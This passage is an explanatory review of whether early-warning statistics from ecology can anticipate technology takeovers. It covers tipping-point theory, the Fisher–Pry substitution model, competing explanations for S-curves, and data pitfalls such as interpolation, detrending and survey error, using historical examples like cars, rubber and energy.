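# Do early-warning statistics work on technology takeovers? Horses, sail, coal, film and electric cars as tests, and what they imply for AI

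## The question and the ideas it rests on

Early-warning statistics measure how a system fluctuates, and researchers use them to try to detect a large change before it happens. Ecologists and climate scientists developed them for events such as a lake turning cloudy or the climate shifting abruptly. They reasoned that a system close to such a change recovers more slowly from small shocks, so its ups and downs grow larger and last longer. Some researchers have since applied the same measures to society, including markets where a new technology is displacing an old one.

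Technology substitution is the replacement of one technology by another that does the same job. Its usual measure is market share, the new technology's fraction of all units in use or of all sales. The incumbent is the technology that dominates beforehand, together with the firms and habits around it. Horses were the incumbent on city streets before motor vehicles, and film was the incumbent in photography before digital cameras. The question is whether someone watching monthly film sales could have seen from the fluctuations alone that a takeover was near. If so, the same method could be tried on delegation to AI, the transfer of tasks and decisions from people to AI systems, where the outcome is not yet known.

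### Stable states, feedback and tipping points

If nearly all of the 300 families at a primary school walk there in the morning, the street outside is quiet, parents regard it as safe, and they keep walking. A wet Monday might put thirty extra cars on the road, but the street would stay quiet enough that most of those families would be walking again by Friday. Walking is therefore a *stable state*, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance. If nearly all the families drive instead, the street is full of cars, parents think it too dangerous for a child on foot, and they keep driving, so driving is also a stable state. The same school with the same families could be in either state, depending on its history.

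A *feedback* is a loop in which a change affects its own further course. Damping feedback shrinks the change, as when the quiet street draws the families who drove on Monday back to walking. Reinforcing feedback enlarges it, as when each extra car makes the street a little worse for people walking and so puts more children into cars. These effects balance somewhere between the two stable states, say at 100 cars. If there are 95 cars, the number drifts back down, but if there are 105, it climbs until almost everyone drives.

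A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state without further pushing. Two weeks of snow might put 120 cars on the road, above the balance point of 100, and the number would keep climbing after the thaw. The balance point itself can also move. If through traffic from a new housing estate grows each year, it takes fewer school cars to make the street feel dangerous, and the balance point falls from 100 cars to 80, then 60, and towards the handful that a walking school normally has. When it gets there, walking can no longer sustain itself, and the next drizzle is enough to end it. Cutting the through traffic back to last year's level would not bring the walkers back, because by then the school's own cars fill the street.

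The literature calls both kinds of threshold tipping points. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) defines a tipping point in the spread of innovations as a critical mass, at which one more adopter ultimately brings in most of those who remain. In the example, that is the hundredth car. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) places the tipping point in the surrounding conditions, which here means the level of through traffic at which the walking state vanishes (a "fold bifurcation" in mathematics). Early-warning statistics depend on a stable state growing weaker, but a snowfall can carry the school past its critical mass without any weakening beforehand.

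The term "tipping point" has been used loosely from early on. It comes from sociology, where it described the share of black residents past which white residents left American neighbourhoods, as Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*. They note that some current definitions allow gradual change, while others require a feedback, a threshold and a new state that persists. Under either kind of definition, abruptness alone doesn't establish whether a change is a tipping point.

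To apply this picture to technology, we treat the incumbent's dominance as the stable state. Boulton and colleagues do this for petrol and diesel cars, with resistance from manufacturers and consumers as the damping feedback. Krueger and colleagues add settled habits, entrenched political systems and money already sunk in infrastructure. For the newcomer, production experience makes the product better and cheaper, which attracts more buyers and leads to more production. Only evidence from each case can show whether these loops produce two coexisting stable states or one state slowly gives way to another.

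### Critical slowing down

Let x be the deviation from the stable state: the number of school cars above the usual handful. Close to the stable state, the pull back is proportional to the deviation,

dx/dt = −λx,

where λ is the recovery rate. The solution is exponential decay, x(t) = x(0)·exp(−λt). An observer who counts cars at a fixed interval Δt therefore finds that a constant fraction of any deviation survives from one count to the next. That fraction is

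φ = exp(−λΔt).

Small shocks keep arriving in the meantime. If t now numbers the observations, the series follows

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise.

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). The coefficient φ equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation of each value with the one before it. (Scheffer and colleagues write the same model with λ as a negative number.)

The variance follows in one step. In a steady series the variance V is the same at every observation, and the new shocks are independent of the old deviation, so V = φ²V + noise variance. Rearranging gives

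V = noise variance / (1 − φ²).

*Critical slowing down* is the fall of λ towards zero as a stable state loses its stability. As λ falls, φ approaches 1, so the denominator shrinks and the variance grows without limit. With the noise variance set to 1, the formulas give the following values.

| Lag-1 autocorrelation φ | Shock remaining after five observations | Observations until half the shock has gone | Variance |
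|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 13.5 | 10.26 |

A rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9 thus multiplies the variance by about four (5.26/1.33 = 3.95), even though the shocks are no bigger. Each shock fades more slowly, so the next one adds to more of what remains.

Scheffer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated population under harvest. At a low harvest rate, the lag-1 correlation was 0.76 and the standard deviation was 0.016. At a rate close to collapse, they were 0.90 and 0.091. The rise in correlation alone would have increased the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.5, but the actual increase was more than fivefold. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that researchers often report variance alongside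 autocorrelation because variance also responds to things other than slowing down.

In *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), which predates most of this literature, Wissel (1981) explained why the recovery rate, λ, should fall near a threshold. He pictured the state of an ecosystem as an object sliding downhill in a landscape, with each stable state at the bottom of a valley and a ridge between the valleys. The steeper the sides, the faster the object returns to the bottom. As conditions approach the threshold, the valley floor and the ridge move together and merge. The valley flattens before they merge, so recovery slows. Wissel showed that near a threshold of this kind, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to it. Plotting the square of the recovery rate against the changing condition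 should therefore give a straight line, and extending that line to zero should locate the threshold without crossing it.

Because of the square root, most of the rise in variance comes late in the approach. If the law held over the whole approach, starting from φ = 0.5, the recovery rate would only have halved after three quarters of the distance. At that point φ would be 0.71 and the variance would be up by half. The fourfold rise in the worked case would not arrive until about 98% of the distance was gone. Scheffer and colleagues are more hopeful, reporting that in various models the slowing starts far from the threshold. But slowing that has started may not yet produce a rise that stands out from chance in a short record.

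### What the statistics need

The formulas hold only if conditions change slowly compared with the speed of recovery. The system then stays near its stable state while that state weakens, and an analyst can treat each stretch of the series as roughly steady. If conditions change too fast, the system may fail to keep up with its moving stable state and end up elsewhere, which specialists call rate-induced tipping. A ten-year takeover is slow compared with a recovery time of a few weeks, but not compared with one of several years, which is plausible wherever adjustment means building ships or power stations.

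Observations must also come often enough to catch a recovery in progress. Suppose a disturbance in a market at first takes one month to fade by half, and later, when the incumbent is much weaker, takes three. In monthly data φ rises from 0.5 to 0.79. In annual data it rises from almost zero to only 0.06, which nobody would notice. Short records add sampling error. *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems* (George, Kachhara and Ambika, 2021) gives a formula for the standard error of an autocorrelation, which it describes as a lower bound. By that formula, an autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from twenty values has a standard error of about 0.2. Many historical series on technology are annual, so the need for frequent observations may by itself rule out a good number of cases.

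The shocks should be random, independent of one another and constant in size. If they grow, variance also grows. If they become more persistent, autocorrelation rises even though the system recovers just as fast. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists this false slowing down among the known failures of the method. Technology markets have been through many wars, fuel crises and policy changes, and these shocks vary in size.

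Lastly, the system must be in a stable state that is losing its stability. A rare extreme event can push a system out of a state that is as stable as ever, and a sudden, permanent change in outside conditions can move it without any gradual approach to a threshold. Scheffer and colleagues list both among the reasons for missed warnings. An outright ban on a technology would be a sudden change of this kind.

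Even when all of this holds, rising statistics indicate only that a state is weakening, not whether it will change gradually or abruptly. Dakos and colleagues note that the same signals also occur before smoother transitions. Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Early warning of critical transitions*. The usual indicators measure only how strongly a system returns from small deviations, but whether it changes gradually or jumps depends on how it behaves further out. They model the deviation u as du/dt = μu + su³, where μ gives the stability that the usual statistics track. The change is gradual if s is negative and a jump if s is positive. In simulated data, they could often recover the sign of s before the transition. They succeeded more often with longer records, stronger noise and data from closer to the threshold, but the last two also make it more likely that a random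 shock will set off the jump before the analyst has an answer. A few decades of sales figures are unlikely to give better results than the simulations.

### From lakes to markets

Dakos and colleagues credit the idea of slower recovery near a tipping point to a paper that Wissel published in 1984, three years after the German paper. The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues brought together slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance as generic signals that might apply to lakes, climates, brains and financial markets. They still had little evidence beyond models. The best was an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, which found that autocorrelation rose before each one.

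*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a stronger test, in which ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete, though the food web was already reorganising by then. Krueger and colleagues report that in five well-documented natural shifts in lakes, the indicators often gave a signal, sometimes years ahead, but agreed poorly with one another. In the empirical studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed, most warnings performed well in the majority of cases. That is encouraging, but a review of known transitions doesn't measure how often the statistics rise when no transition follows.

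Scheffer and colleagues observe that systems such as the climate are one of a kind, so researchers have little chance to learn from many similar transitions. Technology takeovers could help because they are numerous. Many are finished, their dates are known, and tax offices, trade associations and statistical agencies counted the horses, ships, tonnes of coal and cameras. An analyst can cut a series off before the takeover, compute the statistics and check them against what happened. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on tipping points in nature and society, proposes two measurements for such social systems: the time a series takes to recover after a known event, and the long-run trend in its lag-1 autocorrelation. When the coming change is desirable, Boulton and colleagues speak of an "early opportunity signal", because governments and investors could use it to decide when to push for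 the change.

Markets differ from lakes because people look ahead. In finance, Scheffer and colleagues note, traders who discover a predictable pattern eliminate it by profiting from it. A manufacturer who expects to lose may cut prices or close factories early, which changes the fluctuations that an analyst measures. Boulton and colleagues call it "less clear" whether early-warning signals precede tipping points in societies than in nature, and their study of advertisements for electric cars is one of the few direct attempts to find out.

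They also mention the switch from horse-drawn carriages to cars, which took about a decade at the start of the twentieth century, after some twenty years of change and competition between technologies. They say it "seemingly" passed a tipping point. That qualifier matters because if the horse's dominance was never a stable state with a threshold at its edge, the variance before 1900 could not test the statistics, whether it was flat or rising.

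## How to tell a smooth takeover from one that tipped

An analyst needs to know why users switched to tell whether the horse, or any other incumbent, was close to a threshold. Market shares alone are seldom enough to work this out, because most takeovers follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, and quite different processes can produce that shape.

### The Fisher–Pry model

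The standard description of a takeover comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. If f is the newcomer's market share, their model is

df/dt = αf(1−f),

where α is a positive constant. Growth depends on the share the newcomer already has, f, and on the share it has yet to take, 1−f. At 2%, nearly the whole market is still open, so the share grows almost exponentially at rate α. At 98%, there is hardly anything left to win.

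The solution is the logistic curve. On the log-odds scale it becomes a straight line with slope α,

ln(f/(1−f)) = α(t − t₀),

where t₀ is the date at which the newcomer reaches half the market. The *takeover time* is the time it needs to go from 10% to 90%. Over that stretch the odds, f/(1−f), rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81, so

takeover time = ln 81/α ≈ 4.4/α.

(The original paper writes the slope as 2α, as Peterka and Fleck (1978) note in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, so in its notation the constant is 2.2.)

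A takeover time of 12 years gives α = 4.39/12, or about 0.37 per year. The odds grow 81-fold in that time, and 81 is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, so they triple every three years.

| Years since the newcomer reached 10% | Odds (new : old) | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 : 81 | 1.2% |
| −3 | 1 : 27 | 3.6% |
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 12 | 9 : 1 | 90% |

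The newcomer's share grows fastest when it reaches 50%, at α/4 or about 9 percentage points a year. Growing from 1% to 10% takes six and a half years, and for most of that time the newcomer looks like a minor product.

Fisher and Pry fitted the model to 17 substitutions. The takeover times, which Peterka and Fleck reproduce, range from about 8 years for detergent replacing soap in Japan to 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. When Fisher and Pry scaled time by each case's takeover time, the 17 records fell close to a single line. Total output is much less regular than market share because a boom or slump can move the sales of both technologies together.

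Nakicenovic (1985), in *Patterns of Change*, gives as the model's basic assumption that once a substitution has reached a few percent, it will proceed to completion along the logistic curve. This follows from the equation if α is constant and positive, since nothing then stops the growth, but there are good reasons to doubt that α stays that way. Fisher and Pry's list consists largely of substitutions that were already well advanced, so it can't show how many others stalled at 5%. It also includes a forecast that plastics would replace half the metal in cars by 1981, ten years after the paper appeared, but cars are still mostly metal by weight.

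Nakicenovic also found that successive energy sources in the United States peaked at between 50% and 70% of the market, because the next newcomer arrived before they had taken the whole market. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, judge that the model tends to overestimate future shares, and they describe later versions with a ceiling below 100%. They also note that the usual derivation, in which an innovation spreads like an infection, assumes that nobody who adopts it ever gives it up. That assumption rules out reversal, so a good fit to the curve cannot show that a takeover was irreversible.

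### Three processes that produce an S-curve

Adoption can follow an S-curve even when nobody copies anybody else. In *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, Kandler and Steele (2009) modelled a population with unequal incomes in which each person buys once the price drops below a fixed fraction of their income. When the price fell exponentially, the model produced an S-curve.

A slightly different spread of incomes gives exactly the Fisher–Pry curve. Let m be the price that half of users would pay, and let the odds that a user will pay a price p be (m/p)^k, where a larger k means that users are more alike. If the price falls exponentially at rate b, these odds grow exponentially at rate α = kb, so the log-odds rise in a straight line. If the price falls by 10% a year and k is about 3.5, the takeover lasts 12 years, as in the table above.

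In a smooth takeover, no state loses stability. At today's price each user has one best choice, and if a dock strike delays some purchases, those users buy once the ships arrive. This recovery takes equally long whether the newcomer has 1% or 10% of the market, so lag-1 autocorrelation should not rise, but variance still can. When the newcomer has 1%, a small price fluctuation makes few users switch, because few are close to their switching price. At 10%, the same fluctuation makes about nine times as many switch, and the variance it causes is about 80 times as large. An analyst who watched only the variance of the raw share would report a warning of tipping even though no state was losing stability.

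In another process, the newcomer starts out worse than the incumbent and becomes better. Peterka assumed that producers of each technology expand by reinvesting their profits, so the cheaper technology grows faster. Spinrad (1980) explains in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters* that this leads to logistic curves. With two technologies that need equal capital, α is the newcomer's cost advantage divided by the capital needed per unit of yearly output. If capacity for one tonne a year costs £1,000 and the newcomer makes a tonne for £370 less than the incumbent, α is 0.37 and the takeover lasts 12 years. If the newcomer's tonne costs £370 more, its share shrinks at the same rate.

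The advantage often shrinks as the newcomer spreads, because it wins its most suitable uses first. A simple equation for this is

df/dt = f(a − bf),

where a is the growth rate of the newcomer while it is still rare, and b measures how fast its advantage runs out as it spreads. While a is negative, the share settles at zero. Once a is positive, it settles at a/b, which rises continuously from zero. If a climbs to equal b and stays there, the equation is Fisher and Pry's, with α = b.

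Critical slowing down does occur here. While a is negative, a few firms may try the newcomer and then drop it, and the share they add fades at rate |a|. At a = −0.5 per year, half of it is gone after 1.4 years, but at a = −0.1 that takes 6.9 years. This slowing happens while the newcomer's share is close to zero, often before anyone has begun to count it. After a turns positive, the share returns to its new resting level at rate a, so recovery speeds up again as a grows. The early-warning statistics therefore peak when the advantage a changes sign and fall during the visible part of the takeover.

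(If the newcomer's advantage were the same in every use, the resting share would go straight from zero to one when the advantage changed sign. Even then, the market would never have two stable states under the same conditions, and a renewed disadvantage would send the newcomer back down from any share.)

The remaining process needs a critical mass, c. Its simplest equation is

df/dt = rf(1−f)(f−c),

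where r sets the overall speed and c lies between 0 and 1. Below c the share shrinks to nothing, and above c it grows until the newcomer has the whole market. For the school street of the previous section, c was 100 cars out of 300 families, or one third. Kandler and Steele describe a similar "commonness threshold" in social learning, above which people copy a practice because it is common.

When f is small, the equation reduces to df/dt = −rcf, so the share recovers from a disturbance at rate rc. If r is 1.5 per year and c falls from 30% to 5%, the lag-1 autocorrelation of annual data rises from 0.64 to 0.93. Once c is 5%, a sales campaign that lifts the newcomer's share to 6% can start the takeover. But a larger campaign, like the snowfall at the school, could have started it while c was still 30%, without recovery slowing beforehand. Lamberson and Page, in *Tipping Points*, would call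 a takeover started by the larger campaign a "direct" tip, and one caused by the gradual fall in c a "contextual" tip.

The table sets out what each process leads one to expect, if the shocks themselves stay the same.

| Process | Lag-1 autocorrelation before takeoff | Variance of the share before takeoff | The change itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users differ and cost falls | Flat | Can rise as more users come near their switching price | Gradual; reverses if the cost goes back up |
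| Newcomer's advantage turns positive | Rises while the share is near zero, then falls | Rises while the share is near zero, then falls | Continuous; reverses if the advantage does |
| Critical mass | Rises if c falls gradually; flat if a sudden push carries the share past c | Same as autocorrelation | A jump between two stable states; persists after the push ends |

Autocorrelation should therefore stay flat before a takeover driven by falling cost, so counting a flat result as a missed warning would be a mistake.

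### What the shape of the curve can show

In principle, the critical-mass process bends the log-odds line. Dividing its equation by f(1−f) gives a slope of r(f−c), which increases as the share grows, whereas the Fisher–Pry slope is constant. With r at 1.5 per year and c at 5%, the takeover again takes 12 years, but the newcomer takes 7.4 years to get from 10% to 25% and less than one year to get from 75% to 90%. In the Fisher–Pry table, each of those steps takes three years.

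That contrast depends on r and c staying constant for a decade, which they rarely would. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, points out that prices, production capacity and the rival products all change during a takeover, partly because of the takeover itself. A process that is logistic at every moment can therefore produce a curve that is not logistic, and he concludes that nobody can deduce the underlying dynamics from the curve's shape. Many real curves grow fastest before the halfway mark, whereas a fixed critical mass produces the fastest growth after it, but changing conditions could also explain this. According to the introduction to Peterka and Fleck's report, historical data are also usually too "grainy" to tell the logistic from its rivals.

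Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, is more hopeful. He argues that contagion, social influence and social learning each leave a characteristic "footprint" on the adoption curve, even when users differ. In the working-paper version, he says the method can help weigh how plausible each mechanism is, but is no substitute for good data on individual adopters. A few dozen annual market shares from the age of sail may be too few even to weigh plausibility.

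### Why the inflection point is not a threshold

The *inflection point* of an S-curve is the moment of fastest growth, which on the Fisher–Pry curve comes at a 50% market share. The same process drives growth before and after it. If a bad year cuts the newcomer's share from 52% to 47%, the share starts growing again, just as it did when it first passed 47%. The inflection point is easy to mistake for a tipping point because the change looks most dramatic then, and the dispute over whether solar power has "tipped" is partly due to this confusion.

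In the critical-mass process, the threshold and the inflection point are far apart. With c at 5%, the threshold is at 5% and growth there is zero, so a newcomer that has only just passed it may seem stuck for years. The inflection point comes at about 68%, long after the outcome has become clear, so an analyst who mistook it for the threshold would look for early warnings years too late.

Phillips, Hwang and Limprayoon examined the question in *Inflection points and industry change* (2016) because Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, had popularised the phrase "strategic inflection point" for moments when a company must adapt or fail. They report that logistic curves have no tipping point. The Bass model, a standard marketing model in which some people adopt independently and others imitate them, has what they interpret as a tipping point, but it lies early on the curve, far from the inflection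 point.

In a version of the Bass model with resistance to change, the number of would-be imitators put off by resistance peaks close to the inflection point and then falls. Phillips and his co-authors regard this peak as the point where the battle between supporters and opponents is won or lost, but growth in their equation is positive at every share below 100%, so resistance can only delay the newcomer. The peak is therefore not the kind of threshold that early-warning statistics could detect.

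### Slowing down before a continuous change

When f is close to zero, the changing-advantage process and the critical-mass process follow the same equation. The share fades at rate |a| in the first and rc in the second, and if these rates are equal, the fluctuations have the same autocorrelation and variance. As in the model of Sanders and colleagues, the processes differ in the next term, which hardly affects small fluctuations.

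*Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) gives the most direct demonstration, using a simulated pasture under increasing grazing. The same model collapses suddenly from one stable state to another, declines sharply but continuously, or declines smoothly with no threshold, depending only on how much vegetation the land can support. The paper computes the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation from 200 simulated observations at each level of grazing. Both statistics rise in all three cases, though least steeply in the smooth one, where recovery slows but never stops.

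They then tested a model in which grazing drives the vegetation continuously down to zero, which mathematicians call a transcritical bifurcation. This is the mirror image of a newcomer whose advantage turns positive. Both statistics peaked where the vegetation died out, as they had before the collapse. The gentler rise in Kéfi and colleagues' smooth case can't be used to tell the kinds of change apart in a single market, because that comparison used the same model with the same noise and 200 observations at every step. A market with one history has no second curve to show whether its rise is steep or shallow.

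The absence of warning signals doesn't show that a takeover was smooth, either. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) showed that, in fairly simple ecological models, the usual signals can be absent before a catastrophic collapse. Whether they appear depends on how the slow recovery is spread across the system's variables. For a technology, the slowing might appear in orders for new factories while the analyst studies retail sales.

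### Evidence that can separate the processes

Kéfi and colleagues list other signs that a system has a threshold: past abrupt shifts, observations that cluster around different states, and known mechanisms that can produce two stable states in a model. For technology takeovers, the most useful evidence is what happens when conditions change and then change back.

The difference is clearest when support is withdrawn. Suppose a government pays £2,000 towards each new boiler of a certain type and then stops. Sales fall back towards their old level if users had switched only because of the price, but keep growing if the boiler has passed a critical mass, because installers now know the product and neighbours recommend it. This persistence fits the definition in the book chapter *Social tipping points*, which requires a shift to be difficult to reverse.

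Boilers last for many years, so an analyst has to look at sales rather than the stock in people's homes. The subsidy may also have made the product permanently cheaper by giving manufacturers practice, in which case sales would hold up without any critical mass. The test is therefore convincing only if the price users pay has gone back up.

The processes also respond differently to a temporary push. In the 12-year takeover, a campaign might lift the newcomer from 10% to 25% overnight. If the share simply follows the price, it returns to its old line once the campaign ends. If growth feeds on the newcomer's own share, as in the Fisher–Pry equation, the share continues on a parallel line three years ahead of the old one. If there is a critical mass of 20%, the campaign turns a failure into a complete takeover.

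Two pieces of historical evidence favour smooth change. During the Second World War, the United States tried hard to replace natural rubber with synthetic. Peterka and Fleck found that the wartime figures were the main outliers from the common line of the 17 substitutions. If the effort had carried synthetic rubber past a critical mass, its line should have been steeper afterwards, but it was only disturbed for a time.

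Nakicenovic reports something similar for American energy, where the shares of coal and oil left their long-term trends in the 1940s and 1950s, as those of fuel wood and animal feed had in the 1860s and 1870s. Some departures lasted more than two decades before the shares returned to trend. That looks more like a market following outside conditions than one that had crossed a threshold. But a trend line fitted to a finished record tends to make any departure look temporary, and the early figures for wood and feed are rough estimates at five-year intervals.

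Breaks in the log-odds slope are easier to find but harder to interpret. A change of sign means the newcomer has gone from losing share to gaining it. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka describe such reversals in American steelmaking, where intensive research kept changing which process was most competitive. A slope that steepens as the share grows is consistent with either a critical mass or a price that has begun to fall faster. If the break coincides with a new law or tax, that is the most likely cause.

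Dattée (2017) notes that in many substitutions the incumbent's sales also drop suddenly, rather than declining smoothly as standard models predict. In his simulations, these drops result from interactions between performance, prices, information and differences among customers. So before counting a sudden drop as a tipping point, an analyst would still have to show that the market could have stayed in its old state under the same conditions.

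Comparing similar markets can help distinguish a smooth takeover from one that tipped. If adoption has a critical mass, two towns with the same incomes and prices can remain at different levels of adoption because of their histories. A single year's data won't show this reliably, because even ordinary Fisher–Pry takeovers spend most of their time below 10% or above 90%. Towns that merely started at different dates will therefore also cluster at the two ends. Hybrid corn in the United States illustrates the difficulty. Kandler and Steele show that states farther from eastern Iowa adopted it later and at different speeds, which would fit a habit spreading between neighbours, but would also fit farmers in different places facing different economic conditions.

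Spinrad mentions favourable technologies that never spread widely because they stayed "unfashionable" until their whole industry declined. These technologies may have needed a critical mass of adopters that they never reached. The evidence for this would be much stronger if the same technology, at the same price, had taken over in a neighbouring country and stayed there.

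## How to compute the warning statistics on an adoption series

If the historical evidence suggests that an incumbent stood near a threshold, an analyst can then check whether the fluctuations changed beforehand. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the usual procedure in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, illustrating it with simulated ecological data. The analyst keeps only the record from before the takeover, removes its trend, and computes the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of what remains in a moving window. Finally, the analyst checks whether any rise in these statistics is larger than chance would produce.

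The 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues lists packages for R, Python and MATLAB, so the statistics are easy to compute. The hard part is the data, because the statistics can rise in adoption records for several reasons unrelated to stability.

### Share, sales or stock

An adoption series for motor cars can measure the number on the road (the stock), the number bought each year (the sales), or the new technology's share of either. The stock is usually the worst choice for durable goods. If one car in fifteen is scrapped each year, then of a thousand extra cars sold this year, 933 are still on the road next year and 871 the year after. The stock then has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.93 even if sales are uncorrelated from year to year.

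The autocorrelation of the stock of cars measures how long cars last. If their average life lengthens from ten years to fifteen, the autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.93 and the variance of the stock rises by 47%, even if buyers choose as before. Epidemiologists can likewise use either the number of people infected or the number of new cases, and *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* compares the warning statistics on both.

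Sales respond faster, but they have faults of their own. Buyers who expect a tax rise in April buy in March and stay away afterwards, which pushes autocorrelation down. Monthly sales also follow the seasons. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, point out that in a seasonal system the statistics depend strongly on the phase of the cycle. An analyst of camera sales therefore has to compare each December with other Decembers before computing anything. (Boulton and colleagues avoided the stock by using advertisements for electric cars.)

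Using market share largely cancels out booms and slumps in the whole market. But if there are only two technologies, the incumbent's share is one minus the newcomer's, so the two series have identical variance and autocorrelation, and a rise in one is not confirmed by finding the same rise in the other.

### Equal intervals, without filling the gaps

Lag-1 autocorrelation needs observations at equal intervals, which historical records often lack. Dakos and colleagues warn in the 2012 guide that filling the gaps by interpolation, such as drawing straight lines between the known points, can create spurious correlation.

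Interpolating a ten-yearly census greatly inflates lag-1 autocorrelation. If the census values fluctuate at random around a constant level, with no correlation from one census to the next, joining them with straight lines and reading off a value for every year gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.985. If the record switches from interpolated census values to actual annual counts halfway through, autocorrelation falls at the join and can hide a genuine rise. If the annual counts come first, autocorrelation jumps at the join and looks like a warning.

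Rolling totals also inflate autocorrelation. Consecutive twelve-month totals share eleven months, so even if monthly sales are uncorrelated, the totals have an autocorrelation of 0.92 from one month to the next. The analyst therefore needs the separate monthly figures. With census data, the analyst should keep the ten-year spacing, which leaves five values for a forty-year period.

Sparse observations weaken autocorrelation more than variance as a warning signal. Suerhoff and colleagues give the variance of a system under continuous random shocks as σ²/2λ, where σ is the strength of the shocks and λ is the recovery rate. The formula doesn't include the time between observations, so if recovery becomes half as fast, the variance doubles even in annual snapshots too far apart for autocorrelation to show the change. But the test then relies on variance alone, which can rise for many other reasons.

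### Fluctuations that grow with the share

One such cause is survey error. If a survey asks n randomly chosen people whether they own the new product, and the true share is f, the sampling variance of the measured share is f(1−f)/n. This variance rises about ninefold as f goes from 1% to 10% (0.09/0.0099 = 9.1), even if the system has not become less stable.

Converting the shares to log-odds, the natural scale for a Fisher–Pry takeover, reverses the problem, because the sampling error is then largest when f is near 0 or 1 and smallest when f is one half. Statisticians have long used the arcsine of the square root of f instead, which keeps the sampling variance roughly constant. The table gives the standard deviation of the survey error for 1,000 respondents.

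| Scale | At a share of 1% | At a share of 10% | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share f | 0.31 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points | Ninefold rise |
| Log-odds | 0.32 | 0.11 | Ninefold fall |
| Arcsine of √f | 0.016 | 0.016 | None |

Random survey error also lowers the measured autocorrelation, because each sample has an independent error. Suppose the true fluctuations have an autocorrelation of 0.5 and, at a share of 1%, the same variance as the survey error. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.25. At a share of 10%, with the true fluctuations unchanged, the total variance is five times as large and the measured autocorrelation is only 0.05. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends trusting the result only if both statistics show similar trends, and this effect is a good reason to follow that advice. A complete register of sales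 has little of this problem. With 200,000 cars sold a month, the same formula gives an error of 0.02 percentage points at a share of 1%.

A market share cannot fall below zero, which limits how much a small share can fluctuate, even in data from a complete register. A newcomer with 0.5% of the market, for example, cannot lose a whole percentage point. If typical fluctuations are always a fifth of the share, their standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 1 percentage point as the share rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the variance grows a hundredfold. Taking logarithms removes this growth, because a fluctuation of a fifth is the same size on a log scale at any share.

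The 2012 guide uses log(z+1) for values close to zero, where z is the observed value. This works for counts but leaves small shares written as fractions almost unchanged, since 0.05 becomes 0.049 and 0.005 remains about 0.005. Rounding also causes problems near zero, because a table that reports shares to the nearest whole percent may show a decade of zeros, which have zero variance and undefined autocorrelation.

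### Cutting the series before removing the trend

The statistics concern the old state while it is still stable, so the sample has to exclude the takeoff. If the takeoff is included, it looks very much like a warning. For example, if the 12-year Fisher–Pry takeover from the previous section is cut off when the newcomer reaches 10%, a straight line fitted to the last ten annual values leaves deviations of about 1.2 percentage points, because the curve bends. The same fit to the ten years before that leaves deviations of 0.04 points. The variance has risen about a thousandfold, even though the series has no fluctuations.

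If we add uncorrelated random fluctuations of 0.3 points, autocorrelation also rises, from near zero in the earlier decade to about 0.4 in the later one, where the bend dominates. Requiring both statistics to rise therefore does not prevent a false warning here.

Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, used a fixed rule to decide where to cut the series. In their simulations, the transition began at the first of ten consecutive observations below a set threshold, and they discarded the data from that point on. They could choose the threshold by running their model without noise, which nobody can do with a market. A historian of technology could still apply one rule to every case, such as the first of three consecutive years above 1%, instead of judging by eye when each curve takes off.

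Moving the cut back a few years is a useful check because it removes any leak. It may also remove much of a genuine warning, since most of the rise in variance comes late in the approach.

The analyst removes the trend only after cutting the series. The usual method is Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours on both sides and subtracts the result from the data. If the analyst smooths first, values from the takeoff enter the averages just before the cut. Smoothing over too narrow a width removes the fluctuations along with the trend, and in the 2012 guide some narrow widths turned the expected rise in standard deviation into a fall. Smoothing over a very wide one leaves the trend's bend in the data. With thirty or forty annual values, there may be no width that avoids both problems.

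### The moving window and Kendall's τ

The analyst now computes the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation within a window at the start of the detrended series, moves the window forward by one observation and repeats. The window is commonly half as long as the series. With 40 annual values, that gives 21 windows of 20 years each, and so 21 values of each statistic.

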